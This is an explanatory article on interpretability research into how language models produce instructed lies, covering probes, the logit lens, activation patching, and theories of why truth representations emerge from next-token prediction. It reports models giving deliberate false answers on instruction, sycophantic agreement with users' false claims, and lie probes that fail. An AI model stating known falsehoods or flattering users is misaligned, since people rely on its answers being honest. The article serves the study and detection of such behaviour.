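# What the late layers of language models do with truth: producing false answers or predicting the next token

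## How does a language model turn a question into an answer, layer by layer, and how can researchers look inside?

A large language model is a program that reads text and computes how probable each possible next token is. Tokens are whole words, pieces of words, or punctuation marks. Chat assistants write their replies by repeating this computation, adding one token each time. If a user asks such a model whether Paris is in France, it answers correctly. If the user first tells it to lie, it often gives the opposite answer, although it can still state the fact when asked to answer honestly. Each computation passes through several dozen processing steps, called layers. Researchers disagree about what the late layers, roughly the last third, do with the truth when the model has been told to lie. These layers may replace the truth with a falsehood, prepare the next token the same way they always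 do, or only make small adjustments to an answer that earlier layers have already determined.

Most of the evidence comes from mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal computations as well as its inputs and outputs. Its experiments are easier to follow with an example prompt: "Is this statement true or false? Paris is in France."

### From the prompt to "True"

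The model first splits the prompt into tokens. Short, common words are usually one token each, and rarer words are several. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). Chat software also adds a few tokens to mark where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. The position of the last token before the reply is the *answer position*. The vector there determines the first token of the answer, so researchers examine it in most of the experiments on lying.

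Each token starts out as a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The model keeps one such running vector for each position and updates it at every layer. This running vector is the *residual stream*. In the notation of Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, the update at layer l is a plain addition:

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here h(l) is the residual-stream vector at one position after layer l, a(l) is the output of the layer's attention block, and m(l) is the output of its MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, a small neural network.

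Attention moves information between positions. It consists of several dozen heads that work in parallel. For the position it is updating, a head computes a query vector and compares it with a key vector from each position up to and including that one:

weight on position j = softmax over j of (query · key_j / √d)

Here d is the length of these vectors, and the softmax turns the comparisons into positive weights that sum to 1. The head uses these weights to average a third set of vectors, the values, and adds the result to the stream. Each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions. The stream at "Paris" therefore contains no information from the later word "France". The model can first combine the two at "France", and the answer position has access to the whole prompt. An instruction to lie usually comes at the start of the prompt, so it can alter every vector after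 it, including those of the statement.

The MLP block works on each position separately. It takes the stream after attention has added its output, expands it into a much longer vector, applies a nonlinear function and shrinks the result back to the original length. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes attention as mainly routing and combining information, and MLPs as often transforming it and retrieving facts. On that account, attention would bring "Paris" and "France" together in the example, and MLPs would supply much of what the model has stored about Paris. Particular heads or MLPs can depart from this tendency.

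Because every layer only adds, the final vector is the starting vector plus everything that all the blocks have written:

h(L) = h(0) + a(1) + m(1) + … + a(L) + m(L)

No layer can simply delete what an earlier one wrote. To cancel it, a later layer has to add a vector pointing the opposite way. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, use this property to judge whether a layer erases or strengthens what it finds: they check whether its output points against the stream or along it. (The models they study also rescale the stream before each block takes it in, a step which the equations above leave out.)

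The last step is the *unembedding*. It multiplies the final vector by a matrix and so produces a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities, from which the model draws the next token, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) sets out. For a true-or-false question only one difference matters:

P("True") / P("False") = exp(score of "True" − score of "False")

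A lead of 3 points makes either "True" or "False" about twenty times as probable as the other. The answer reverses if the difference between their scores changes sign. Because the final vector is a sum, any layer could contribute to that change, and we can't tell from the architecture alone which ones do.

### Why layer numbers need converting

Experiments on lying use models with different numbers of layers, so layer 20 can be in the middle of one network and in the first quarter of another. Dividing a layer's number by the total number of layers gives its *relative depth*, which can be compared across models.

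| Model | Layers | Relative depth of layer 20 | Late layers begin near |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32 | 63% | layer 22 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 42 | 48% | layer 29 |
| LLaMA-2-70b-chat | 80 | 25% | layer 54 |

Converting layer numbers to relative depths can show that results are closer than they look. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) predicted a model's "True" or "False" from its activations, the vectors inside it. Their predictions were most accurate near layer 14 in the Llama model and near layer 21 in the Gemma model, which are relative depths of 44% and 50%.

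There is some evidence that relative depth is a sensible way to compare models of different sizes. Csordás and colleagues took two Qwen 2.5 models, one with 1.5 billion parameters and a deeper one with 14 billion, and fitted a linear map from every layer of the first to every layer of the second. The maps were most accurate between layers at the same relative depth, as if the larger model had spread the same computation over more layers. However, they tested only one pair of models from one family. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), which uses a nearly identical measure to compare models that read charts, warns that equal depth does not imply identical computation. Differences of a few percentage points between models are therefore too small to interpret, but the gap between 25% and 75% is large enough.

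### Two tools for reading

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train on the activations of one layer. To find out whether the truth of a statement is readable at layer 14, they run thousands of statements like the one about Paris through the model, save the vector x at the answer position and fit weights w and a constant b so that

P(true) = σ(w · x + b)

comes out high for true statements and low for false ones; σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The test then uses statements that played no part in the fitting. Long and colleagues trained on 5,000 examples per layer and instruction and tested on another 5,000, with whole topics held out so that a probe could not succeed by memorising words.

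A common score for probes is the *AUROC*, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. A perfect ranking gives 1, random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfectly reversed ranking gives 0. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) discusses a probe for lies, read at layer 20 of the 80-layer Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, that reached 0.12 on replies in which the model denied knowing an answer it did know. The probe should have scored lies higher, but it usually scored honest replies higher. A probe with such a low AUROC has detected a real difference but got its direction wrong. AUROC measures only ranking, so a high value doesn't guarantee that a probe will flag lies at a given threshold. A probe trained in the same way at the model's middle layer ranked these lies well but flagged none of them at the strict threshold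 that the benchmark prescribes.

The *logit lens* applies the unembedding to the residual stream at an earlier layer, as though the network stopped there, and lists the tokens with the highest scores. The method needs no training. Lincroft and colleagues show a model processing a sentence about the Eiffel Tower. At layer 20, at the token "Tower", the lens ranks "France" first and "Paris" third.

The logit lens assumes that intermediate vectors already have the format of the output. Often they do not, and early layers then yield noise even where the information is present. This matters for a question about late layers, because an answer may seem to arise late when it was present earlier in a form the unembedding could not decode. A variant, the tuned lens, reduces the mismatch by learning a small translation for each layer. Barez and colleagues point out that this translation may hide intermediate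 steps, because it is trained to match the final prediction at every layer.

A more basic limit of both the probe and the lens is that they show what an observer can read from a layer without showing that the rest of the network uses it. Some of the information in a vector may be left over from earlier processing and unused by any later layer.

### Two tools for intervening

*Activation patching* tests whether a model uses a given activation to produce its answer. The experimenter runs the model on two similar prompts, then runs the second prompt again with one activation replaced by its counterpart from the first run. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of" normally leads to "Rome". When they copy the layer-20 vector from "Tower" in the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run at the same layer, the answer becomes "Paris". The lens had ranked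 "France" first for that vector, so its top token was a poor guide to the vector's effect on the answer.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that the conclusion depends on the direction of copying. If activations copied from an honest run make a lying run truthful, they are sufficient to restore the honest answer. If activations copied from a lying run spoil an honest answer, the activations they replaced were necessary for it. The guide also recommends measuring the difference between two tokens' scores in addition to counting changed answers, because most effects of patching add up in scores, whereas probabilities exaggerate effects near a tipping point and hide them elsewhere.

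What a patch shows also depends on what is copied. A successful patch of the whole residual stream shows that the answer, or what determines it, is in place by that layer, but not which layers contributed to it. At the final layer, such a patch at the answer position always transfers the answer, because the unembedding has no other input. To show that a particular layer contributed, an experimenter has to patch only what that layer adds, a(l) or m(l), or the output of single heads.

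*Ablation* is a cruder method, in which the experimenter switches a component off, usually by setting its output to zero, and observes how the model's behavior changes. Huan and colleagues searched Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for the attention heads whose removal most reduced lying on request. With 12 of its 1,024 heads set to zero, the model gave false answers only about as often as it ordinarily makes mistakes. However, *The Hydra Effect* (2023) cautions that setting an output to zero typically puts a network in a state unlike any it met in training, so the damage may occur because later layers receive unusual input, not because a specific function was lost. Replacing the output with its average, or with its value on another input, reduces this problem. An unchanged answer also doesn't prove that the component was unused, because other pathways may carry the same information.

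### Telling a lie from a mistake

A model that places the Colosseum in Paris may simply be wrong. An *instructed lie* is a false answer that a model gives on instruction to a question it answers correctly when asked to be truthful. As in the ordinary idea of lying, the model says the opposite of what it believes, but here its belief is tested by asking it to answer truthfully. The definition does not require a wish to mislead anyone. Liars' Bench, the benchmark that Al Zami and colleagues use, similarly defines a model's belief as whatever the model consistently asserts under no pressure to lie.

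Researchers usually give a model the same statement with an instruction to be honest and with an instruction to lie, then compare the two runs. Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023), in *Localizing Lying in Llama*, ran an early version of this experiment on LLaMA-2-70b-chat. They used true and false statements on six subjects, including cities, animals and chemical elements, and kept only those that a smaller model of the same family labeled correctly with a probability above 0.85. They wrote two system prompts telling the model to be honest and eight telling it, in various wordings, to lie or give wrong answers.

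When told to lie about a false statement, the model tended to begin with filler such as "That's simple!" before it reached "true", whereas "False" was often its first word. Measuring only the first token therefore made the model look biased towards "False". So the experimenters wrote the opening of the reply themselves, for instance "Oh that's an easy one! The statement is definitely", so that the next token had to be the verdict. With such openings, the honest prompts reached accuracies above 95% and the best lying prompts often fell below 5%. A score that low is evidence that the model has the right answer, since guessing on a two-way question yields about 50%. A score near 50% under a lying instruction, such as Long and colleagues record for the small Gemma-2-2B, is therefore not evidence of systematic lying.

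Campbell and colleagues' filter checks what a different, smaller model knows, so it can let through questions that the large model can't answer. On chemical elements, the large model scored only 65% under the honest instruction with one opening and 89% with another, so some of its "lies" on that subject may have been errors. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, pair each trivia question with one honest and one lie-inducing prompt, drawn from 64 of each kind, and keep only questions that the tested model itself answers correctly under a neutral prompt. However, some of their prompts ask for role-play, and a model that takes on a part might also adopt the false belief, in which case its answer would no longer count as a lie under their definition.

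The paired design also complicates the use of probes. The *prescribed answer* is the one that follows the instruction, so it matches the truth under an honest instruction and is the opposite of the truth under a lying one. A probe trained only on successful lies can therefore score perfectly whether the layer represents the truth or the prescribed falsehood, since each label is the other with its sign reversed. Campbell and colleagues avoid this problem by training probes on honest runs and testing them on lying ones. If the probe still ranks true statements above false ones, the layer represents truth in the same way under both instructions. If the ranking reverses, the signal the probe was trained to detect in the honest runs has changed sign in the lying runs.

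## What are the rival explanations, and what does each predict?

Researchers have proposed three explanations of what late layers do when a model gives an instructed lie:

- On the *deceptive-output explanation*, late layers have the special job of replacing a known truth with a falsehood when the context calls for one.
- On the *next-token explanation*, late layers represent whatever helps to predict the next token, and they use the same machinery for true and false answers.
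- On the *formatting explanation*, earlier layers have already settled the answer, and late layers only adjust its wording, spelling and confidence.

### The deceptive-output explanation

The argument for a deceptive stage starts from behaviour. LLaMA-2-70b-chat scored far below chance when told to lie, so Campbell and colleagues reasoned that it must first estimate whether a statement is true and then negate its estimate. If the negation comes second, the layers near the output are a natural place to look for it. However, low accuracy doesn't establish that order, because another route would produce the same answers. An instruction to lie could instead change, early on, which word the model uses when a statement matches the facts. The model would then answer "False" to "Paris is in France" without first arriving at "True" and negating it. Both routes need information about the truth.

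Long and colleagues state the late version most clearly. Their linear probes could predict a model's "True" or "False" answer from a middle layer under truthful, neutral and deceptive instructions. They concluded that the factual signal survives the middle layers and later layers then raise the score of the opposite token, so deception works through "a late-stage change in token selection".

This conclusion doesn't follow from the probes. Long and colleagues trained a separate probe for each instruction to predict the word that the instruction called for. The probe for lying runs may have decoded the truth and inverted it, so the model's own reversal could come before or after the middle layer. If a single probe had predicted the right word under every instruction, the reversal would already have happened by the middle layer, leaving later layers nothing to reverse. In the same paragraph,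 they suggest that the model handles the instruction in the middle of the network, and they acknowledge that they ran no causal tests such as patching.

Their other evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation vector into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. In the Llama model, one feature at layer 16 was active almost only under truthful prompts, while one at layer 32, the last, was active under deceptive prompts but not truthful ones. Long and colleagues suggest that middle layers suppress the truth and late layers amplify the false answer. But a feature that activates with the instruction may represent only the instruction and not help produce the answer.

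A broader version of the explanation divides the second half of the network into three stages. The model first works out the relevant facts, then adjusts them to suit the context, and finally turns the result into words and tokens. Deceit would happen in the second stage, somewhere past the network's midpoint. Campbell and colleagues traced the reversal in LLaMA-2-70b-chat to a point less than a third of the way through, much earlier than this version proposes. The staged version might still hold for harder lies. An invented story has to be plausible and consistent, which may take more layers than the single negation needed for a true-or-false lie.

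### The next-token explanation

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) stated the core of the next-token explanation in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, while explaining which layers they chose for training classifiers to tell true statements from false ones. They expected the last hidden layer to contain this information but to be "primarily focused on generating the next token", and they expected layers near the input to deal mainly with low-level features of the text. So they tried five layers of each 32-layer model, from the middle one to the last. Their remark about next-token generation was a guess and concerned only the final layer, but it fits what they found in one of their models, where the classifiers worked better at layer 20 than at the last layer.

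The main reason for this explanation is the model's architecture. Anything that affects the next token must end up as a difference between token scores, whether the model is producing a lie, an honest answer or a comma.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, gives a newer and more detailed version of the next-token explanation. It uses a method related to the logit lens to estimate, for each layer, which words an activation tends to make the model produce now or later. Between about 38% and 92% of the network's depth, in the "workspace" layers, the top words often name abstract concepts that persist from one token to the next. In the last few layers, the "motor" layers, the top words switch to the token that the model is about to output. If the late layers begin at 67% of the depth, most of them are workspace layers.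 The study therefore supports the next-token explanation for roughly the last twelfth of the network, but provides much less evidence about the rest of the last third.

The comparison with a motor system can also support the deceptive-output explanation. If late layers form a kind of action system, its simplest actions might be finishing half-written words. Lying could be a more abstract action, which the model begins once and continues over many tokens. In that case, the late layers would both prepare output and contain a routine for lying.

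### The formatting explanation

An early source for the formatting explanation is *interpreting GPT*, the post that introduced the logit lens. From lower to higher layers, the lens's top tokens typically went from nonsense, to words of the right part of speech, to better guesses. Somewhere in the middle the model had a "pretty good guess" at the next token, and later layers seemed to refine it. If that guess is already the prescribed answer, the late layers only have to settle details. But refining a guess can include replacing it, so this pattern alone doesn't show that the answer is fixed by the middle layers.

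*Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) describes cases in which a model carries out a user's routine request without correcting a factual error in it. The model's internal state registered the error whether or not the model corrected it. When it did not, its early layers attended relatively little to the words containing the error, and the decision to comply formed in its middle layers. At layers 19 to 27, attention to those words rose to more than twice the level in the comparison cases, but the model still complied. The late layers could thus have used the error, but the answer stayed the same, as the formatting explanation would predict. However, nobody had asked this model for a falsehood, and attention weights show where a head gets its information, not what effect that information has.

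### Why the explanations overlap

When a model follows an instruction to lie and answers "False", its late layers prepare the next token, as they do for every answer. The dispute is over whether those layers also contain a mechanism specific to falsehood.

The deceptive-output explanation therefore claims both that such machinery exists and that it is in the late layers. Evidence for the first claim may not support the second. Huan and colleagues set individual attention heads to zero in layers 11, 13 and 15 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and found that only a few of the 84 heads in those layers mattered for lying. They describe these few as "very specific dedicated building blocks". The model has 28 layers, so these heads are between 39% and 54% of the way through it, well before the last third. Setting a head to zero also shows only that lying depends on it, and the head may have other uses.

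*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) gives some evidence that models use many of the same attention heads for instructed lying and for sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user's false claim. The study ranked heads by how strongly they write to the residual stream during each task. Across seven models, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.73 to 0.93. The overlap among the highest-ranked heads varied more. In Qwen3-8B, 25 of the top 34 heads were the same for both tasks, but in Phi-4 only 10 of the top 40 were. That is still ten times the overlap expected by chance, but the other 30 heads could be doing something specific to lying. The strength of a head's output is also an indirect measure of its role, since a head can write a large vector that has little effect on the answer.

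A late change from a true answer to a false one doesn't have to involve a mechanism for lying either. In an example from *TRACE* (2026), 15 models were given a question about astrology with a false premise, and none was asked to lie. In all 15, the truthful answer gained support before the final layer returned to a false stereotype.

Some of the disagreement about what late layers are for comes from two meanings of "for". In one sense, a layer is for whatever training selected it to do. Pretraining adjusts every layer to improve next-token prediction, so in this sense every layer is for prediction, including any that turn truths into falsehoods. (Chat models are also trained later with rewards for whole replies, which complicates this.) In the other sense, a layer is for what it does in a given run, such as adding a vector that raises the score of "False". A layer could be for prediction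 in the first sense and for falsehood in the second, because human writing contains lies, and reversing a known fact would help to predict what a liar writes next. Training on prediction alone could therefore produce machinery specific to falsehood. Researchers have to examine particular runs to find out whether it has, because the training objective is the same either way.

### The four cases

A small amount of notation makes the predictions easier to compare. Let t = 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Let r = 1 if the instruction is to lie and 0 if it is to be honest. The prescribed answer is then

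a = t XOR r

where XOR ("exclusive or") gives 1 if exactly one of its inputs is 1, and a = 1 stands for the answer "True".

| Statement | Instruction | t | r | a | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Be honest | 1 | 0 | 1 | "True" |
| Paris is in France | Lie | 1 | 1 | 0 | "False" |
| Paris is in Italy | Be honest | 0 | 0 | 0 | "False" |
| Paris is in Italy | Lie | 0 | 1 | 1 | "True" |

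Under the honest instruction a equals t, and under the lying instruction it equals 1 − t, so only data from both instructions can separate t from a. The two agree in two of the four cases, so a probe that reads only t predicts a no better than chance.

A linear probe also can't calculate a from t and r. If we draw the four cases as the corners of a square, with t along one side and r along the other, the two cases with a = 1 are at opposite corners. No straight line separates them from the other two, and the best line classifies only three of the four correctly. If a linear probe reads a accurately under both instructions together, the model must have combined truth and instruction by that layer. However, linear probes can often read the XOR of two features from a language model even when the task has no use for it. A readable a is therefore evidence that the model has computed the prescribed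 answer, but not that it uses that answer later.

Training a probe on honest runs and testing it on lying ones, as Campbell and colleagues did, can mislead if a layer holds both t and a. Recode the two as T and A, with values of +1 and −1, and suppose that the layer's vector is

x = αT·u + βA·v

where u and v are perpendicular directions of length 1, and the positive numbers α and β give the strength of each signal. In honest runs A = T, so true and false statements differ along the direction αu + βv. A probe that points in this direction produces these scores:

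honest runs: (α² + β²)T

lying runs: (α² − β²)T

If β is larger than α, the probe ranks the lying runs in reverse order, so its AUROC on them is 0, even though the truth can still be read perfectly along u. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) notes more generally that a probe fitted in truthful contexts may have learned either the correct answer or the model's output. Training the probe on all four cases together, with t as the label, removes this particular ambiguity.

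The same work recommends separating the answer from the symbol that expresses it. For instance, a prompt could let "X" mean true in half the questions and false in the other half. Otherwise, a probe for a may only detect that the word "True" is about to appear, which all three explanations predict near the output. A probe for r is no substitute, because it may detect the instruction rather than the lie. In one control, such probes could distinguish honest from deceptive instructions even when the reply contained no claim that could be true or false.

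### What each explanation predicts

The probes in the table below are trained on all four cases together. "Patching" means taking only what the late attention and MLP blocks add to the residual stream in an honest run and copying it into a lying run about the same statement.

| Test | Deceptive-output | Next-token | Formatting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late-layer probe of t | Succeeds where the late layers begin, because they need the truth in order to replace it | Succeeds as far as the truth helps to predict coming tokens | Could succeed or fail; the answer no longer depends on t |
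| Late-layer probe of a | Succeeds only after the late layers have made the reversal | Succeeds near the output, equally for honest answers and lies | Succeeds from the start of the late layers onwards |
| Late-layer patching | Makes the lying run truthful | May change the answer, but no more readily than in tasks without lies | Changes wording or confidence; the answer stays false |
| Harmless request for the opposite answer | Late layers work differently than they do for a lie | Late layers work as they do for a lie | Late layers work as they do for a lie, after an earlier reversal |

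Patching should distinguish the deceptive-output explanation from the formatting explanation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model lies about Paris and its final score for "True" is 3 lower than its score for "False", a difference of −3. On the deceptive-output explanation, the late layers might receive a difference of +4 and add −7. If we replace their contribution with the +1 that they add in an honest run, the difference becomes +5 and the model answers "True". On the formatting explanation, the late layers might receive −2 and add −1. The same replacement gives −1, so the model still answers "False", but with less confidence. The next-token explanation is compatible with either outcome because it concerns how the late layers work, not how much of the answer they contribute. It can also be true together with the formatting explanation.

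The probe of t is the weakest of the four tests, because the truth can stay readable long after the model has stopped using it. The timing of a is more informative, because the formatting explanation requires the prescribed answer to be in place before the last third of the network, while the deceptive-output explanation requires it to appear in that last third.

Only the harmless request directly tests whether the machinery is specific to falsehood, and its wording matters. One of the eight prompts that Campbell and colleagues classed as lying is an instruction to output "True" if a statement is false and "False" if it is true. It doesn't mention deceit, and anyone who knows the rule can recover the truth from the reply. If the same late components reversed the answer under this prompt and under an explicit instruction to lie, they would be general machinery for reversing answers. The deceptive-output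 explanation could still be right that late layers carry out the reversal, but it would be wrong that they have a special role in lying.

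## Why would predicting text require a representation of truth?

All three explanations assume that a language model holds some information about which statements are true. But pretraining only teaches the model to predict the next token of text that people have written, and some of that text is false. The model might learn what people tend to write without needing to distinguish true sentences from false ones.

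Azaria and Mitchell argued that distinguishing true statements from false ones helps a model predict text. After "The sun orbits the Earth", a text is likely to say that this is a misconception from the past. After "The Earth orbits the sun", it is more likely to turn to the other planets. The two sentences contain the same words, so a model that predicts both continuations well must register more than which words have appeared. Azaria and Mitchell therefore expected to be able to read the truth of a statement from a model's internal state.

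On their account, a model can represent truth and still state falsehoods without aiming to deceive. It produces one token at a time and can't take a token back. Once it has written "Pluto is the smallest", few correct endings remain, and a version of GPT-4 continued with "dwarf planet in our solar system", although Pluto is the second largest. When a sentence has many correct endings, a false one can also be more probable than any single correct one.

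The orbit example does not show that a model needs a general representation of truth, because the model could memorise that corrections tend to follow this famous error. A general representation would improve prediction only if falsehoods about unrelated subjects had similar effects on the text that follows.

### False statements tend to appear together

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, which holds that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. Someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax, for example, is more likely than most people to add that the Earth is flat.

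As a check, they took about 71,000 mentions of events in 2,913 news articles, which annotators had labelled as certainly true or certainly false. About 2.1% were false. Among pairs of mentions from the same article, both were false 0.09% of the time, twice the 0.044% expected if they were independent. Finding one false event in an article raises the chance that another is false from about 2% to about 4%. This is weak support, because the labels record whether the text presents an event as having happened. In "The minister did not resign", the resignation is labelled false, but the sentence may well be true.

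To study the incentive without such complications, Ravfogel and colleagues generated artificial data. Each example is a sequence of four tokens:

x y x′ y′

Here x and x′ are subjects, such as countries, and y and y′ are attributes, such as capitals. Every subject x has one correct attribute, g(x). For each example, the generator draws a hidden variable T, which is 1 with probability ρ and 0 otherwise. If T = 1, both attributes are correct. If T = 0, the generator picks both at random from the set A of all attributes. The model receives only the four tokens and not the value of T.

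A model that has memorised every fact but ignores the first statement can do no better than

P(y′ = g(x′)) = ρ + (1 − ρ)/|A|

where |A| is the number of attributes. The second term is there because a random pick is sometimes correct by chance. Each wrong attribute gets (1 − ρ)/|A|.

Suppose that there are ten capitals and ρ = 0.8, and that the model has to complete "The capital of Italy is". The best prediction depends on what it has read about France:

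| First statement | Probability of "Rome" | Probability of each other capital |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 82% | 2% |
| "The capital of France is Paris" | 97.8% | 0.24% |
| "The capital of France is Madrid" | 10% | 10% |

If the first capital is "Madrid", then T = 0, so the second capital is a random pick and all ten are equally likely. "Paris" appears first in 80% of examples because T = 1 and in another 2% by chance, so after "Paris" the probability that T = 1 is 0.80/0.82, or 97.6%.

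Training penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. If the text reads "The capital of France is Madrid. The capital of Italy is Berlin", a model that ignores the first statement gives "Berlin" 2% and pays 5.6 bits. A model that has inferred T gives it 10% and pays 3.3. Averaged over all examples, and with a large number of attributes, the saving on y′ is

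H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

This is the uncertainty about T, which peaks at one bit when half the examples are true and falls to 0.08 bits when 99% are. The first term is the saving on true examples and the second is that on false ones. Both savings come from better prediction, so the incentive has nothing to do with honesty.

### How one layer can detect a false statement

The simplest transformer that Ravfogel and colleagues analysed has a single attention head that weights all positions so far equally, followed by a normalisation step that divides the vector by its length. It has no MLP. After training, for each subject token, the head adds the correct attribute and subtracts the subject. For each attribute token, it adds the subject that the attribute belongs to and subtracts the attribute.

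With all strengths set to 1 for simplicity, the contributions after a true statement cancel:

(Paris − France) + (France − Paris) = 0

After a false one they do not:

(Paris − France) + (Spain − Madrid)

These four leftover terms make the vector longer, so the normalisation shrinks everything else in it, including the lead that "Rome" has. The model then predicts the second capital with less confidence.

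The same shrinkage produces a direction that a linear probe can read, because any component that is identical in all sequences is smaller after a false statement. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that without the normalisation step, no linear probe could separate true from false at the first attribute in this model. They also proved that after a false statement, the correct second answer ties for the highest score with the correct first answer. The circuit lowers the probability the model gives to the correct answer, but it doesn't select a particular false one.

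### Facts first, then truth

In a further experiment, they let a one-layer model learn all its parameters, including its attention pattern, from 512 subjects and 512 attributes with ρ = 0.99. Within about 1,000 batches, the model had memorised the facts, and it gave the correct second attribute a probability near 1 even after a false statement. A truth direction appeared quite abruptly, but only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples. At about the same time, the model became less confident after false statements.

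The signal formed mainly where the model could use it. For models of this width, Ravfogel and colleagues report final AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.91 at the second subject, from which the model predicts y′, but only 0.57 to 0.60 at the first attribute. The direction still emerged, more slowly, when 99.9% of examples were true, but not when all of them were. This fits the incentive, since without falsehoods there is nothing to gain from inferring T. (In the simpler model with fixed attention it emerged even then, so a truth direction can also be a by-product of memorising facts.)

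Small transformers with MLPs went through the same two phases when trained on English sentences about topics such as where people work. But the experimenters had again paired true sentences with true ones and false with false, so this doesn't show that ordinary text groups them this way often enough to have the same effect.

Ravfogel and colleagues studied ordinary training using saved checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, an open model trained on web text. They gave the model factual statements to complete, each after a context that was either all true or all false. They measured how often it completed the statements correctly and how well a probe could tell the two kinds of context apart.

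| Training step | Correct completions | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.59 |
| 20,000 | 66% | 0.75 |
| 80,000 | 82% | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 |

Here the two phases largely overlap, possibly because new facts appear throughout a real model's training. The normalisation mechanism didn't carry over either. The truth signal instead built up gradually over many layers. The toy model therefore explains why a truth direction might be worth learning, but not how large models compute it.

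Llama-3-8B behaves as the hypothesis predicts. Given three sentences about which languages people speak, the model assigned the correct language in the third a probability 4.55 times lower when the first two were false than when they were true. Ravfogel and colleagues then took the vector from the average representation of false statements to that of true ones and added it at layer 11, about a third of the way through the model. This tended to raise the probability of the correct language, even after false sentences.

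Such a direction may represent something narrower than truth. In the artificial data, the "true" attribute is the one that appears most often with its subject, and the falsehoods are random. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested how much the randomness matters by training models on maths problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. With random errors, an 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution 59.0% of the probability it divided between that solution and all possible errors, where 50% means no preference. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, the share was 48.8%, so the model did not prefer the truth. With a false rule of another design, there was a slight preference for the truth, for reasons Krestnikov could not identify. The experiments measured preference, not internal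 representations, but they suggest that prediction alone may not separate truth from a coherent and equally common falsehood.

Models also don't always get steadily better at using truth. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave checkpoints of OLMo3 examples of obviously true and obviously false claims, then tested them on common misconceptions and on surprising truths, such as the fact that Mercury's day is longer than its year. As training went on, the model switched back and forth between following what is true and following what sounds true.

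### Truth as a property of speakers

In an older account, *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) suggests that models learn to recognise groups of sources with similar habits. For example, the BBC and the *New York Times* share a style and many beliefs, so a model can treat them as one truthful "persona" and expect accurate statements from it even on new subjects.

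If this account is right, a model should be able to anticipate a false answer before anyone has made a claim. Joshi and colleagues trained probes on a chat model's activations while it read questions about common misconceptions. The best probe predicted from the question alone whether the answer would be truthful, with an F1 score (a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms) of about 65%. Training the model on truthful answers raised its truthfulness on unrelated questions from 39% to 74%, while training on untruthful answers lowered it to 10%. The wording of the questions may explain part of these results, since many contain a false assumption and "no" is often the right answer.

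They also trained small models on arithmetic in which each named source used either the true meaning or a false one for each operator. When some sources were truthful about all the operators, the model predicted that a truthful source would also use the true meaning of an operator that had not appeared with that source in training. The model did not generalize this way when each source was truthful about a different set of operators.

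The accounts differ mainly in the evidence available to the model. Joshi and colleagues label each equation with its source, whereas the four-token sequences of Ravfogel and colleagues contain no source or style, so the model has to compare a claim with a memorised fact. Both accounts can be right about ordinary text, where falsehoods would cluster partly because speakers are consistent.

The speaker-based view has since grown into a general account of chat models. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, used historical figures such as Darwin to test whether a model adopts the beliefs of a character it plays, in which case its truth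 representation should change with the role. They scaled a probe so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones 1. Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B to speak as a character raised the probe's scores for falsehoods the character would have believed by only 0.05, although the model took on the identity in 98% of replies. Prompting also changed the model's statements much more than the probe's scores.

Training on narrowly harmful examples, which makes a model behave badly in general (emergent misalignment), had a larger effect. It raised false statements about historical atrocities by 0.28. So a model can usually speak for someone else without much change to its own record of the facts, but some training changes that record too.

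### What this implies about depth and lying

If a model detects falsehood by comparing a statement with a stored fact, it must retrieve the fact first, so a truth signal shouldn't appear in the earliest layers. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports results consistent with this. At layer 7 of the model it examines, probes for truth mostly picked up whether a sentence was affirmative or negated. By the middle layers, a direction that separated true from false in both kinds of sentence had become dominant.

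The architecture also limits how late the signal can form. Attention at each layer reads the previous layer's output at earlier positions, so nothing the final layer writes at "Madrid" can reach a later token. The model therefore has to compute a statement's truth before the final layer if it is to help predict the whole continuation. In four of five runs of a three-layer model, Ravfogel and colleagues found that the first layer detected the falsehood at the first attribute and the second copied the signal to the next subject. In the very last layers, truth is useful only for predicting the next token. The theory does not imply that the signal disappears there, but the signal has little use once the token scores are settled.

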